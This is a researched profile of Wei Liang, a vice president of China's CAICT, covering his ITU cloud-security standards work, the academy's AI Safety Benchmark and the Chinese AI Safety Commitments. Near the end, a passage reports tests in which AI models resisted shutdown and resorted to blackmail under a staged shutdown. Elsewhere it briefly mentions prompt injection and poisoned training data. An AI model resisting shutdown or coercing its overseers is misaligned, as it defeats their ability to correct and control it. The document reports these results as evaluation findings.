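# Wei Liang's career at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

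## Who Wei Liang is and what his academy does

Wei Liang (魏亮) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer and a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research, standards and testing body under China's industry ministry. He graduated from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and holds the title of professor-level senior engineer, the highest grade for engineers in China's system of professional titles. The title does not imply a university post.

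The most direct source on Wei Liang and his academy is *Wei Liang*, a speaker profile on the event site of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), for a panel on industry in the BRICS countries on 17 September 2025. It gives no year of graduation and no dates for his posts. It lists his fields as communication networks, cloud computing and big data. His duties include research projects under the National Key R&D Program, a major state funding scheme, and under a government programme for the industrial internet (the networking of factories and machines). The list of fields omits security, although he also held a post in a security standards group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The heading above the biography names another organisation, the China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre, and gives his title as "Vice President".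 The biography mentions only the vice presidency of CAICT, so he may not hold two vice presidencies.

### The academy and its ministry

CAICT was founded in 1957 as the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. Its parent has changed with each government reorganisation since. According to its member entry with the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, it became the Telecommunications Research Institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998, and of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in 2008. MIIT regulates China's telecom operators and makes policy for its manufacturers, electronics firms and software firms.

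The academy's English name used to be the China Academy of Telecommunication Research (CATR). It changed to the present one around the middle of the 2010s. ITU's *Liu Duo*, the biography of a former head of the academy, lists her as a vice president of CATR from 2011 to 2015 and president of CAICT from 2016. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, noted that people in the industry still sometimes used the old name. Anyone looking for Wei Liang in older standards records has to search under both names.

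The academy is legally a public research institution directly under MIIT. A count in its own brochure, *产品服务导册* (2021), gives a sense of how close the tie is in practice. Between 2013 and mid-2021, CAICT led the support work for drafting 17 national-level documents, 9 of them issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, and 112 ministry-level documents. These are the academy's own figures, and "support" leaves open how much of the final text its staff wrote.

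Staff also work for both bodies or move between them. ITU's *Wang Jian* lists Wang as currently both deputy director of CAICT's international cooperation department and head of an office in the secretariat of MIIT's committee for ITU affairs. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Yu Xiaohui, previously president of CAICT, as a vice minister of MIIT. The brief notice of the appointment, 人民邮电报's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026), named no successor at the academy.

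CAICT advises on policy, helps write standards, does testing and certification, and organises industry alliances. Its policy advice includes the drafting support just described and a steady output of white papers. DigiChina reads articles and speeches by CAICT's leaders as statements of the ministry's view, and the white papers as partly an effort by MIIT to defend its role against other parts of the party-state that also want to set technology policy. CAICT's experts sit on standards committees, including TC260 (the national committee for information security) and the working groups of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), which writes telecom industry standards.

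Companies deal with the academy most directly through testing. During China's 5G trials, whose third phase ended in mid-2018, CAICT was a key technical certifier, checking whether equipment met performance and other technical standards. It is also one of the outside organisations authorised to take part in the security reviews of network products that China's Cybersecurity Law requires. CAICT does much of this work under the name China Telecommunication Technology Labs, which Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* describes as the academy's brand for testing and certification.

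The alliances bring companies together around a technology that the ministry wants to promote. A recent example is a group for "intelligent optical networks", launched at a Beijing trade exhibition in September 2026. 祝嫣然 (2026) reported in *推进新一代通信网建设，多家通信运营商发声* that CAICT led the preparations under the guidance of an MIIT department, and that the core members include the three big state telecom operators, Huawei and ZTE. One of the group's aims is to unite the industry behind a single technical approach before international standards take shape.

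### The AI industry alliance

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) follows the same pattern. A group of institutions led by CAICT launched it in October 2017. By June 2019 it had more than 250 regular members, more than 125 council members and 29 council vice-chairs, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of an AIIA document. The vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Tsinghua University. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, later put the membership above 500 in 2021 and found that most members were large companies that do not specialise in AI.

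Outside observers differ on how to describe CAICT's place in the alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the alliance as part of CAICT, while New America calls it "pseudo-official". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, describes it as led and managed by CAICT. "Led by" seems the most exact, since the members are separate companies and universities while the secretariat is at CAICT. The two are hard to separate in practice because they run many projects jointly, and the website of an MIIT testing laboratory inside CAICT is a subdomain of the alliance's site.

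AIIA hosts working groups and publishes texts that members can adopt. In May 2019 it released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry and allowed a month for comment. In December 2024 it published the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies signed.

### From a study to a test

Research at CAICT can lead to criteria and then to a test that companies take, as its work on large AI models shows. This account is based on *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. In November 2023, CAICT published a paper on the governance of "large models", the usual Chinese term for systems such as the language models behind chatbots. The risks it discussed included models repeating sexist stereotypes from their training data, people using models to help write code for cyberattacks, and humans losing control over AI systems.

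The academy was already building criteria for judging such models. It released its first evaluation system in 2022 and a second in 2023. An article that July presented the second as a "standard system" for large models. The third version is named Fangsheng (方升), after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. It covers what a model can do, how mature a product is, and how safe its output is.

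For the safety part, CAICT and a committee of AIIA drew up the AI Safety Benchmark, a bank of 400,000 questions in Chinese. In the first round, in early 2024, the testers put 7,343 questions to eight language models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama2. The questions fell into twelve categories, such as gender bias, violent content, dangerous chemicals, personal information and "anti-human tendencies". Each model got two scores:

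- The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately.
- The Safety Score is the share that it either answered accurately and appropriately or refused to answer.

The gap between the two scores is therefore the model's refusal rate. A model that refused everything would get full marks for safety and none for responsibility, which is a good reason to publish both. CAICT released the scores but did not say which model received which.

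By March 2024 the academy had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu. Several experts told the survey's researchers that companies take part largely because a good score helps sell a product.

The first criteria predate the governance paper, and the link between the paper's risks and the benchmark's questions is an inference from their overlap. An evaluation system published by CAICT is not automatically a national standard. CAICT has no power to make law, but it has influence over companies because it can name a problem, propose how to measure it, and then offer the measurement as a service.

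### Ranks and portfolios

None of this becomes Wei Liang's personal work because he is a vice president, and the academy's structure explains why.

Research at CAICT happens in specialised institutes, each with a director (所长) and deputy directors. Chinese newspapers usually quote these leaders on technical matters. For instance, when the government issued a plan for new communication networks in November 2026, Du Ying, a deputy director of the institute for wireless and mobile communications, explained the 6G part in 经济参考报's *新一代通信网建设路线图出炉* (2026). Institute leaders often hold standards posts too. According to MWC Shanghai's *Wei Li*, a deputy director of the cloud computing and big data institute also leads CCSA's group on cloud computing standards.

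The academy also has a chief engineer, a post that Web of Trust Map's *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology* lists alongside president and institute director. In Chinese research bodies of this kind, the chief engineer and their office usually handle technical questions that involve more than one institute, such as research planning and the review of results.

Vice presidents (副院长) rank above the institutes and below the president, and CAICT has more than one at a time. In December 2024, for example, Vice President Wang Zhiqin presented the academy's ten trends for the coming year. A vice president can later become president, as Liu Duo did.

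Chinese public institutions normally divide their work among the head's deputies. Each deputy's share is a portfolio, and the Chinese verb for holding one is 分管, roughly "to be in charge of a part". A vice president with security in his portfolio would supervise the institute that does security research, approve its larger plans, speak for it at conferences and answer to the president for its results. The institute's director would still run it from day to day, and its researchers would write the papers. A portfolio is therefore evidence that a deputy is responsible for a field, but only weak evidence that he wrote its papers. A report from the security institute counts as Wei Liang's own only if his name is on it.

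### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "security", or protection against attackers, and "safety", or protection against accidents and harm. Network security is *wangluo anquan*, data security is *shuju anquan*, and *rengong zhineng anquan* can be translated as either "AI security" or "AI safety". Some translators use both words, as New America did with "secure/safe and controllable" in the 2019 joint pledge.

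The article of the pledge under that heading shows how broad the word is. It calls for developers to make AI systems more resistant to tampering, which an English-speaking engineer would call security. It also calls for humans to be able to supervise a system and take over promptly if control is slipping, which is a standard concern of AI safety. CAICT's benchmark also mixes the two. It covers leaks of personal data and corporate secrets, and since August 2024 it has included attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. It also covers bias, mental health, hostility to humans, and politically sensitive content, the last of which few Western safety tests would include. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may be mostly about any one of these topics, and readers can't tell which from the title alone.

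The word *anquan* matters for Wei Liang's career because it lets one official cover all three subjects without appearing to change fields. It is in the Chinese names of both CAICT's institute for network and data security research (安全研究所) and the AIIA committee behind the benchmark (安全治理委员会). English versions tend to call the first a "security" institute and the second a "safety" committee, which hides the connection. The skills still differ, since knowing how to protect a telecom network helps with prompt injection and data leaks but helps much less with the question of whether a capable AI system would stay under human control.

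### Telling him apart from others

Wei Liang is most likely to be confused with Wei Kai (魏凯), who shares his surname and employer and works on AI. Wei Kai is the director of CAICT's AI institute. 界面新闻's *信通院人工智能所所长一行到亚信安全参观交流* (2026), a news item on a visit to a security company that September, identifies him by that post. He is also the person from CAICT among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 to represent the country in international discussions of AI safety. A mention of "Wei of CAICT" in an article on AI safety may well refer to him.

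Romanisation also causes confusion. In Chinese the surname comes first, so Wei is the family name of 魏亮 and Liang his given name. The China Hi-Tech Fair's report on his 6G keynote (CHTF, 2023) follows this order, introducing him as Wei Liang, "deputy head" of CAICT (another translation of 副院长), and then calling him Wei. English-language forms and databases often put the surname last, which makes him "Liang Wei".

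Liang (梁) is also a common surname, and many given names are spelled Wei. A researcher called 梁伟 is "Wei Liang" on an English title page, and several academics publish under that name. An especially misleading case is the Wei Liang who was first author, with Sun Mingjun, of an ITU publication on how telecom operators can use AI. His surname is Liang. He ran a laboratory at China Telecom's research institute in Beijing, had earlier worked for Huawei in Hong Kong, and has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Sun works at CAICT, so a search for "Wei Liang" together with the academy's name will find this Wei Liang instead.

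The Chinese characters in the name are enough to resolve most such cases. If a record gives the name only in Latin letters, the best guide is the employer listed beside it, which for this Wei Liang should be CAICT, CATR or MIIT.

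## Telecom, cloud and data security work before the vice presidency

Wei Liang led the work on cloud computing security at ITU during its 2013–2016 study period, the earliest part of his career with firm dates. His UNIDO biography only outlines the years before that. It lists communication networks first among his fields, ahead of cloud computing and big data. He may have started in networks and later moved on to the services that run over them, but the order may not be significant. According to the biography, he has also received "many national, provincial and ministerial awards", which it does not name, and industry has widely used his results.

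### Rapporteur for cloud security

ITU publishes its telecom standards as Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Study groups of experts from governments and companies prepare them in periods of about four years. Study Group 17 handles security, which it divides into numbered topics called Questions. Question 8 is cloud computing security.

*Cloud computing security*, ITU's entry for the Question in its 2013–2016 work programme, lists "Mr. Liang WEI" (surname in capitals) as rapporteur and Sang-Woo Lee as associate rapporteur. The entry gives no employer, but the study group's list of officers for the same period gives his affiliation as CATR, the academy's former English name, and his email as a CAICT address under the name weiliang. He can therefore be securely identified as the academy's Wei Liang, although the same is not true of every "Liang Wei"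 in ITU's files.

A rapporteur leads the experts who work on one Question. He plans the work, chairs the meetings, looks for wording that all the participants can accept, and reports to the study group. Under ITU's working rules, he is chosen mainly for his expertise in the subject. Only the study group and the member states can approve a standard. The rapporteur may influence every document in his field, but each has its own editors, and he does not necessarily draft any of them.

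In April 2013, twelve days before an ITU study group meeting, China submitted the *Proposal for Work Suggestion of Cloud Security in Q.8/17*. China submitted it as a member state and the proposal has no personal name on it, so it is not evidence of what Wei himself wanted the group to do.

The experts also met between the study group's main sessions. ITU's *Report of Q8/17 interim Rapporteur group meeting* (2014) covers a meeting in Beijing from 1 to 3 July. ITU's *LS on cloud computing security* (2014), approved on the last day, is a formal letter from Question 8 to Study Group 13, which was responsible for the general design of cloud systems. Study Group 13 was due to meet four days later, and the letter set a deadline of 27 August for a response. Rapporteurs spend much of their time on this kind of coordination, because two groups that define the same system differently will produce incompatible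 standards.

Two years later the experts met in Guangzhou, as ITU's *Report of Q8/17 interim Rapporteur group meeting* (2016) records. ITU's *Q8/17 tutorial* (2016) explained the cloud security work to the experts on all the other Questions. Both the tutorial and the Beijing report list their source as "Rapporteur Q8/17", without naming anyone. Wei held that office, so he was probably responsible for them, although an associate or a colleague could have written them. ITU restricts the papers themselves to its members, so outsiders can see when the group met but not who argued for what.

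### What the Question produced

ITU approved these main Recommendations from Question 8 during the study period:

| Recommendation | Approved | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| X.1601 | 2014, revised 2015 | General framework for cloud security |
| X.1631 | 2015 | Security controls for cloud services, issued jointly with two other standards bodies as ISO/IEC 27017 |
| X.1602 | 2016 | Requirements for software that customers use online |
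| X.1642 | 2016 | Secure day-to-day operation of a cloud service |
| X.1641 | 2016 | Protection of cloud customers' data |

The group also started texts that it finished later, including X.1603, which deals with the data a cloud provider collects when it monitors its own service. Such data can reveal, for example, when a customer's systems are busy and which of them are failing.

Work on Recommendation X.1603 began in September 2015, when Wei was rapporteur, but he is not among the four editors who then prepared the text. ITU's *LS/o on the new work item proposal, Data security requirements* (2015), which notified Study Group 13 of the work, went through five versions in three days. According to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2017), the study group "determined" the draft in September 2017, meaning that it judged the draft ready for formal approval. ITU consulted its member states that October,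 and the Recommendation was not approved until 2018.

The same caution applies to the five Recommendations in the table. As leader of the Question, he was partly responsible for the whole programme, but that does not mean he wrote X.1601 or any other text in it.

### How X.1601 works

X.1601 is the most general of these texts and the best guide to the field that Wei was coordinating. It starts from a definition of cloud computing, which ITU's *Question 8/17* describes as on-demand access, over a network, to a shared pool of resources such as servers, storage and applications. Sharing these resources changes the security problem. Customers depend on another company for much of the physical security and access control they could manage themselves on their own servers, and strangers may be using the same machine.

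The revised edition of the ITU Recommendation *Security framework for cloud computing* (2015) analyses threats and challenges, describes capabilities that could deal with them, and provides a method for determining which capabilities need detailed specification, according to its abstract. A threat is a direct danger, such as a stolen password, while a challenge is a difficulty caused by how cloud services work, such as a contract that leaves unclear who makes the backups. A capability is a general ability to protect something, and a control is the specific measure that puts it into practice.

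The method has three steps:

1. Identify which threats and challenges apply to the service in question.
2. Find the capabilities that would reduce those threats or address those challenges.
3. Derive the controls, policies and procedures that would provide the capabilities.

X.1601 sorts the problems by who faces them: the customer, the provider, or a partner such as a software developer who supports the service. For customers, the threats are data loss and leakage, insecure access to the service, and insiders who misuse their position. Providers also face threats from insiders, and from outsiders who gain administrators' powers.

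The list of challenges is longer. Customers may lose control over how their data is handled, lose privacy, or be unable to leave a provider. Providers have to keep customers apart on shared equipment, comply with the conflicting laws of different countries, and rely on suppliers whose products may have flaws. Unclear responsibility affects all three parties.

An appendix maps the problems to the capabilities, often with several capabilities for one problem. In simplified form, some of the most direct matches are:

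| Threat or challenge | Example | Capability that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Data loss and leakage | A disk fails, or a stranger copies it | Data protection; disaster recovery |
| Insecure access | An attacker logs in with a stolen password | Identity and access management |
| Insider threat | An employee reads customers' files | Access management; operational security |
| Unauthorised administration | An attacker takes over the provider's control panel | Access management; interface security |
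| Unclear responsibility | Each side expects the other to make backups | Security assessment and audit |
| Shared environment | One customer's program reaches another's data | Security of virtual machines; data isolation |
| Conflicting protections | Two security systems block each other | Security coordination |
| Service unavailability | A data centre loses power | Disaster recovery |
| Lock-in | A customer cannot move its data elsewhere | Interoperability and portability |
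| Weak supply chain | A supplier's software contains a hidden flaw | Supply chain security |

Suppose a small online shop keeps its customers' names, addresses and orders in a cloud database, on a server that also holds other companies' data. In the first step, the shop and its provider would pick out the problems that apply to them. Another company on the server might reach the records, a thief might log in as one of the shop's staff, or an administrator at the provider might look at the records out of curiosity. Copies might also remain on the disks after the shop closes its account.

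The second step leads to four capabilities: data isolation and protection, virtual machine security, access management, and operational security. The third step turns these into controls. The provider would separate the shop's virtual machine from the others and encrypt the shop's records with a separate key. Staff would need a second proof of identity besides a password. The provider would log each time an administrator opened the database, and would destroy the remaining copies when the contract ended.

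The shop needs several controls because each one stops only some attacks. Encryption protects the records from a thief who copies the disk, but not from one who logs in as an employee, because the system decrypts the records for anyone with a valid login. It also does little against a dishonest administrator if the provider holds the key. The shop could keep the key itself, but it would then lose its records if it lost the key, so it would have to return to the first step to consider this new risk.

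X.1601 leaves it to more detailed standards to set how strong each control should be and how much a customer should spend on it. The framework helps to show which of those standards are missing. X.1641 fills in the part on customers' data, and X.1642 fills in the part on operations.

### From telecom networks to AI

Question 8 continued after Wei's 2013–2016 term. ITU's *Executive Summary* of the September 2015 meeting reported that Study Group 17 wanted to keep all twelve of its Questions for the next period. The subject of Question 8 then widened as it took on guidelines for securing telecom operators' big data in 2017, and guidelines on machine learning and data security in big data systems in May 2022. Wei is not an editor of the 2017 guidelines, and there is no sign that he had a part in the later ones. Still, these additions show how a specialist in cloud security could move into AI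 without leaving the field, because machine learning uses large stores of data, many of them in the cloud.

A "Liang Wei" also appears as an editor in Study Group 17, on two texts outside Question 8. The first concerned the security of voice calls on 4G networks. Older mobile networks gave each call its own circuit, but 4G networks can carry calls as packets of data, using a system known as VoLTE. Operators then have to protect calls from internet attacks, such as floods of false requests that overwhelm a server. Work on the text began in March 2016, and ITU listed five editors for it in September 2017. It became Recommendation X.1041 in 2018.

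The second text is closer to Wei Liang's later responsibilities. In May 2022 the study group agreed a technical report, "Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology" (TR.sec-ai). ITU's *Executive Summary* (2022) lists its editors as Linlin Zhang, Liang Wei, Huiyun Jing and Junjie Xia. The report came under Question 15, which also handled quantum methods of sharing encryption keys. ITU classes it as non-normative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Judging by its title, the report is about managing security when an organisation uses AI, a narrower subject than the safety of AI systems in general.

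Neither list of editors gives employers, so it is uncertain who this editor is. The other Chinese editors in both entries have their given names first, which would make Wei the surname here. That counts against the China Telecom researcher whose surname is Liang, who is otherwise plausible because he has written about AI for telecom operators. But ITU does not order names consistently. The 2017 summary has both "Junjie Xia" and "Xia Junjie", and the 2022 summary has both "Lijun Liu" and "Liu Lijun". The former rapporteur of Question 8 is the most likely person in both cases, since he had worked in the same study group under the same name. A list of editors with their employers would settle the question.

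Even if both credits are his, they are modest, because he would be one of five editors on the first text and one of four on the second, in a study group where Chinese participants were already very active. China supplied 37 of the 106 written contributions to the 2017 meeting, two of them jointly with South Korea, and 44 of about 100 in May 2022. The credits would show that he continued to work on technical standards after his term as rapporteur and had dealt with AI security by 2022, but not which ideas in the texts were his.

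### The security institute and Chinese standards bodies

It is unconfirmed whether Wei directed CAICT's security institute between his ITU post and the vice presidency, though the role would fit well there. His UNIDO biography mentions no institute post, and ITU's lists of editors do not include job titles. His work on cloud security does not show that he held the post, because a rapporteur can come from any part of the academy. The institute's studies of 5G, the industrial internet and data security therefore cannot be credited to his direction in this period.

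Any posts Wei held at CCSA or on national standards committees are also unconfirmed, though it is plausible that he held some, since CAICT's senior engineers often do. His biography lists industrial internet research without a date or a stated link to the security institute.

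## Vice president: security duties and AI safety work

Wei Liang was a vice president of CAICT by 15 December 2023, when CHTF published a report on his keynote that described him as the academy's deputy head. He cited figures for the end of October in the speech, so he gave it between then and the report's publication. The date of his promotion is unknown. ITU's list of officers for 2013–2016 gives his employer but not his rank, so he may already have been a vice president then. But a rapporteur's work suits a specialist engineer better than an executive who supervises whole institutes, so he was most likely promoted between 2016 and 2023.

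### Whether security is in his portfolio

It is unconfirmed whether Wei Liang's portfolio includes security. His two dated appearances as vice president, in 2023 and 2025, were about other subjects.

The 2023 keynote was about mobile networks. Wei said that China had more than 3.18 million 5G base stations, and that the price of a 5G module (the part that connects a machine to the network) had fallen below 500 yuan, or about $70. He said 6G would bring "immersive communication" and shorter delays, and would help combine AI with the industrial internet. He also expected AI and big data to help networks increasingly run themselves. He therefore discussed AI as a tool for networks and a reason to build them, and CHTF's short report on the speech includes nothing about AI's risks.

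A keynote at a technology fair is weak evidence of what a vice president oversees, because vice presidents often speak for the whole academy. The fields listed in Wei Liang's UNIDO profile are better evidence, and they don't include security. But the profile also omits his ITU work on cloud security, so he may have security duties now that it doesn't list.

His colleagues' activities suggest that no single vice president handles everything to do with *anquan*. On 20 October 2026 another vice president, Ao Li, spoke about AI risk at a financial forum in Beijing. According to 澎湃新闻's *中国信通院敖立* (2026), Ao argued that false outputs and unexplainable decisions are inherent in AI, and that protective measures can reduce the risk to an acceptable level but not to zero. Ao said insurance could then turn the remaining unpredictable risk into a cost that a company can plan for. The speech may reflect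 Ao's portfolio, or only the forum's focus on insurance.

CAICT has a security institute, but its AI institute, which Wei Kai heads, has its own department of safety and governance. A vice president could supervise the security institute without supervising the AI institute. Even if a document put security in Wei Liang's portfolio, he would not necessarily be responsible for the academy's work on AI safety.

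### The BRICS panel and centre

The UNIDO panel on 17 September 2025, "Scaling BRICS Industrial Competencies", lasted forty minutes. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The panel's announced subject was how these countries could adopt AI in industry faster by sharing solutions, training and centres of expertise. The announcement is a programme entry that does not mention safety or record what Wei said.

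The profile lists the China-BRICS AI Development & Cooperation Centre beside the title "Vice President", but it is unclear whether he holds a post there. Under "My organisation", the profile gives the centre's mission as joint research, training and knowledge exchange among BRICS countries.

He may be a vice president of both CAICT and the centre. A simpler explanation is that whoever filled in the form entered his CAICT title in one box and the centre in the next, because he was speaking on the centre's behalf. The second explanation fits better with his biography, which mentions only the CAICT post. The centre's own list of officers would show whether he is a vice president there.

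### His place in the AI industry alliance

Wei Liang is also not confirmed to hold any post in AIIA. The post that would matter most is chair of its Security and Safety Governance Committee, which is responsible for the AI Safety Benchmark.

Other people hold the documented roles. Yu Xiaohui, then president of CAICT, was also AIIA's secretary-general in July 2025. AI Standards Hub's *Naying Hu* identifies Hu Naying as head of the committee's governance group. Hu works in the safety and governance department of CAICT's AI institute, which suggests that the committee draws at least some of its staff from Wei Kai's institute. This is another reason not to assume that Wei Liang, a former security specialist, runs the committee.

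### The AI Safety Commitments

The alliance's best-known work on AI safety is a set of voluntary pledges that 17 companies adopted on 24 December 2024. CAICT drafted them and published them through AIIA. The text, in China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has six parts:

1. **Risk management.** The company names a leader responsible for AI safety, forms a specialist team, and manages risks from development through to deployment.
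2. **Model testing.** Before releasing or updating a model, the company has a team attack it to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. Large models also need tests for uses such as medicine, finance and law.
3. **Data protection.** The company looks for "poisoned" training data, meaning data that someone has altered to corrupt the model. It also encrypts business data and limits who can see it.
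4. **Infrastructure security.** The company monitors the hardware and software that run its AI, stages mock attacks on them, and prepares a plan for incidents.
5. **Transparency.** The company tells the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. **Research.** The company studies newer risks, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and shares the results.

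The third and fourth pledges resemble Wei Liang's ITU standards, but only in subject. They apply ordinary cloud security measures (encryption, access control, penetration tests and incident response) to the machines and data behind an AI model. The second and sixth pledges are further from that field because they concern what the model does. Neither the text nor the list of signatories names Wei, and there is no record of him drafting any part of it.

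Most of China's leading AI developers signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, and start-ups such as Zhipu and MiniMax. DeepSeek also signed and appears on the English list as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. Two state telecom groups, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom, signed as well.

*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, called the pledges the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. It compared them with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and which three Chinese firms had signed. Both sets are voluntary and ask for transparency and basic safety research. The Seoul commitments put more weight on thresholds, which are levels of danger that a company defines in advance, such as a model's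 ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The company also decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.

Under the Chinese text, each company is to set "realistic safety risk baselines" at a level it chooses. A cautious company and a careless one could therefore both keep the first pledge, as long as each had a baseline and a team.

### What changed in July 2025

CAICT led the release of a revised version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Yu Xiaohui presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a second research institute under MIIT. CAICT's announcement, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), includes the full text and does not mention Wei Liang.

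The first five pledges are almost the same as before. In a new seventh pledge, on international cooperation, companies promise to join global discussions, exchange methods for finding and controlling risks, and help teach the public about AI. The 2024 pledges came from an industry alliance, whereas members of the China AI Safety and Development Association launched the 2025 text. This change fits the new pledge because the association's role is international.

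CAICT's announcement describes the revision of the sixth pledge as adding the prevention of "frontier" risks, those of the most advanced systems, but the revision also removed the 2024 sentence about bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. Under the new wording, companies pledge to study how people could abuse AI in high-risk settings and to prevent it. The pledge is now mainly about people who misuse AI, whereas the old version covered systems that might behave badly without anyone intending it. It no longer mentions loss of control explicitly, though a company could still study that under the general promise of safety research.

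### Evidence of compliance

The pledges have no binding enforcement, and CAICT has relied on reporting by the signatories instead. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked them to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate models. It also encouraged them to share their risk assessment methods, and pointed to documents by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

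In July 2025, 18 companies publicly reported what they had done under the six headings, according to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The report also counts 22 signatories, five more than at the start. CAICT has a website for the disclosures.

These numbers measure what companies report rather than safety itself. A company's own account can show that it has a safety team, but not whether the team can delay a product. The CAICT report's examples of internal measures include China Mobile's staff guidance on risks in AI infrastructure and services, and the bodies that Tencent and Alibaba set up to govern AI safety. These are real steps, but they are easier to take than holding back a model that has failed a test.

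CAICT openly explains in its report why outsiders find it hard to check more. The industry has no agreed safety benchmark, and organisations use different methods and data, so their results are hard to compare. Companies also have no common channel for sharing information about incidents and weaknesses. The academy is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks. If the standard follows the pattern of CAICT's earlier work on large models, the academy could test companies against it, which would be a stronger check than companies' own accounts.

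### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT and AIIA already run one such test, the AI Safety Benchmark, which had a broad first round in early 2024. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, it was the only one of three Chinese safety benchmarks reviewed that had regular updates, but those updates had become narrower. The update for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, covered only hallucination, the tendency of AI models to produce false statements that sound plausible.

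The CAICT report distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In the first, an answer contradicts known facts, and testers can detect it by comparing the answer with a reference source. In the second, an answer departs from what the user supplied. For example, a model asked to summarise a contract might add a clause that the contract does not contain. Testers can't detect this with a reference source and have to compare the summary with the original document.

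All 15 models in the published results had hallucination rates above 10 percent, and the rates varied widely. The CAICT report, citing the academy's AI institute, also gives rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

A rate of 10 percent means that at least one in ten answers to the test questions failed. The rate in everyday use may be lower, because testers may choose questions that models find hard. The results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones CAICT tested.

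The narrow focus of the May 2025 update seems to have been temporary. By January 2026 the academy had a second version of the benchmark's framework, and its account of AIIA's testing covered harmful content, data security and ethics, both in models that describe images and in models that generate them. CAICT and AIIA present the benchmark as institutional work, and no part of its design, testing or publication is documented as Wei Liang's work.

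### Where his expertise would apply

The same CAICT report helps show how useful a background in cloud security would be in this work. Its cover and preface name the academy rather than any person, so it is not evidence of Wei's own views.

Some of the problems it describes are close to his old field. One concerns Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computers. When organisations used it to host DeepSeek's models, the program by default left a network connection open without requiring a login. Outsiders could then reach the model and take sensitive material, feed it false information or put it out of service. This is insecure access, one of the threats in Recommendation X.1601, and the remedy is still to check who is connecting and limit what they can do. Wei's former study group at ITU also held a workshop on AI security in July 2025, which covered how to establish the identity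 of AI agents.

Other problems have no real equivalent in cloud security. The report cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs when faced with a staged shutdown. An access control system would not have prevented either result, because the models were using access they already had.

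CAICT similarly doubts that companies' existing systems for managing network and data security are adequate for AI. Traditional data security rules, for example, often do not cover where training data comes from or how developers clean it. The report proposes combining management rules with technical protection during a model's development, deployment and use. A cloud security specialist would have most to offer during deployment. If Wei Liang does supervise some of CAICT's AI safety work, he would depend on the AI institute's specialists for much of the rest.

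### The change of leadership in 2026

Yu Xiaohui, the person most visibly associated with the pledges, left the academy for the ministry in September 2026. He had been its president and, as 人民邮电报 noted, deputy secretary of its Communist Party committee. Three days after the move was announced, Xinhua (2026) reported a speech he gave as vice minister at a telecom exhibition in Beijing. He called on the industry to prepare for AI's effects on the design of communication networks. Wei Liang had made much the same link between AI and networks in 2023.

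Yu's successor as president of CAICT is unconfirmed, and so is whether Yu gave up his post as AIIA secretary-general. AIIA's follow-up on the pledges does not depend on Yu alone, because CAICT provides its secretariat.

There is no confirmed change in Wei Liang's post either. Ao Li was still a vice president a month after Yu's appointment, so the academy had not replaced all its deputies at once. The UNIDO profile confirms Wei as a vice president only as of September 2025, a year before Yu left.
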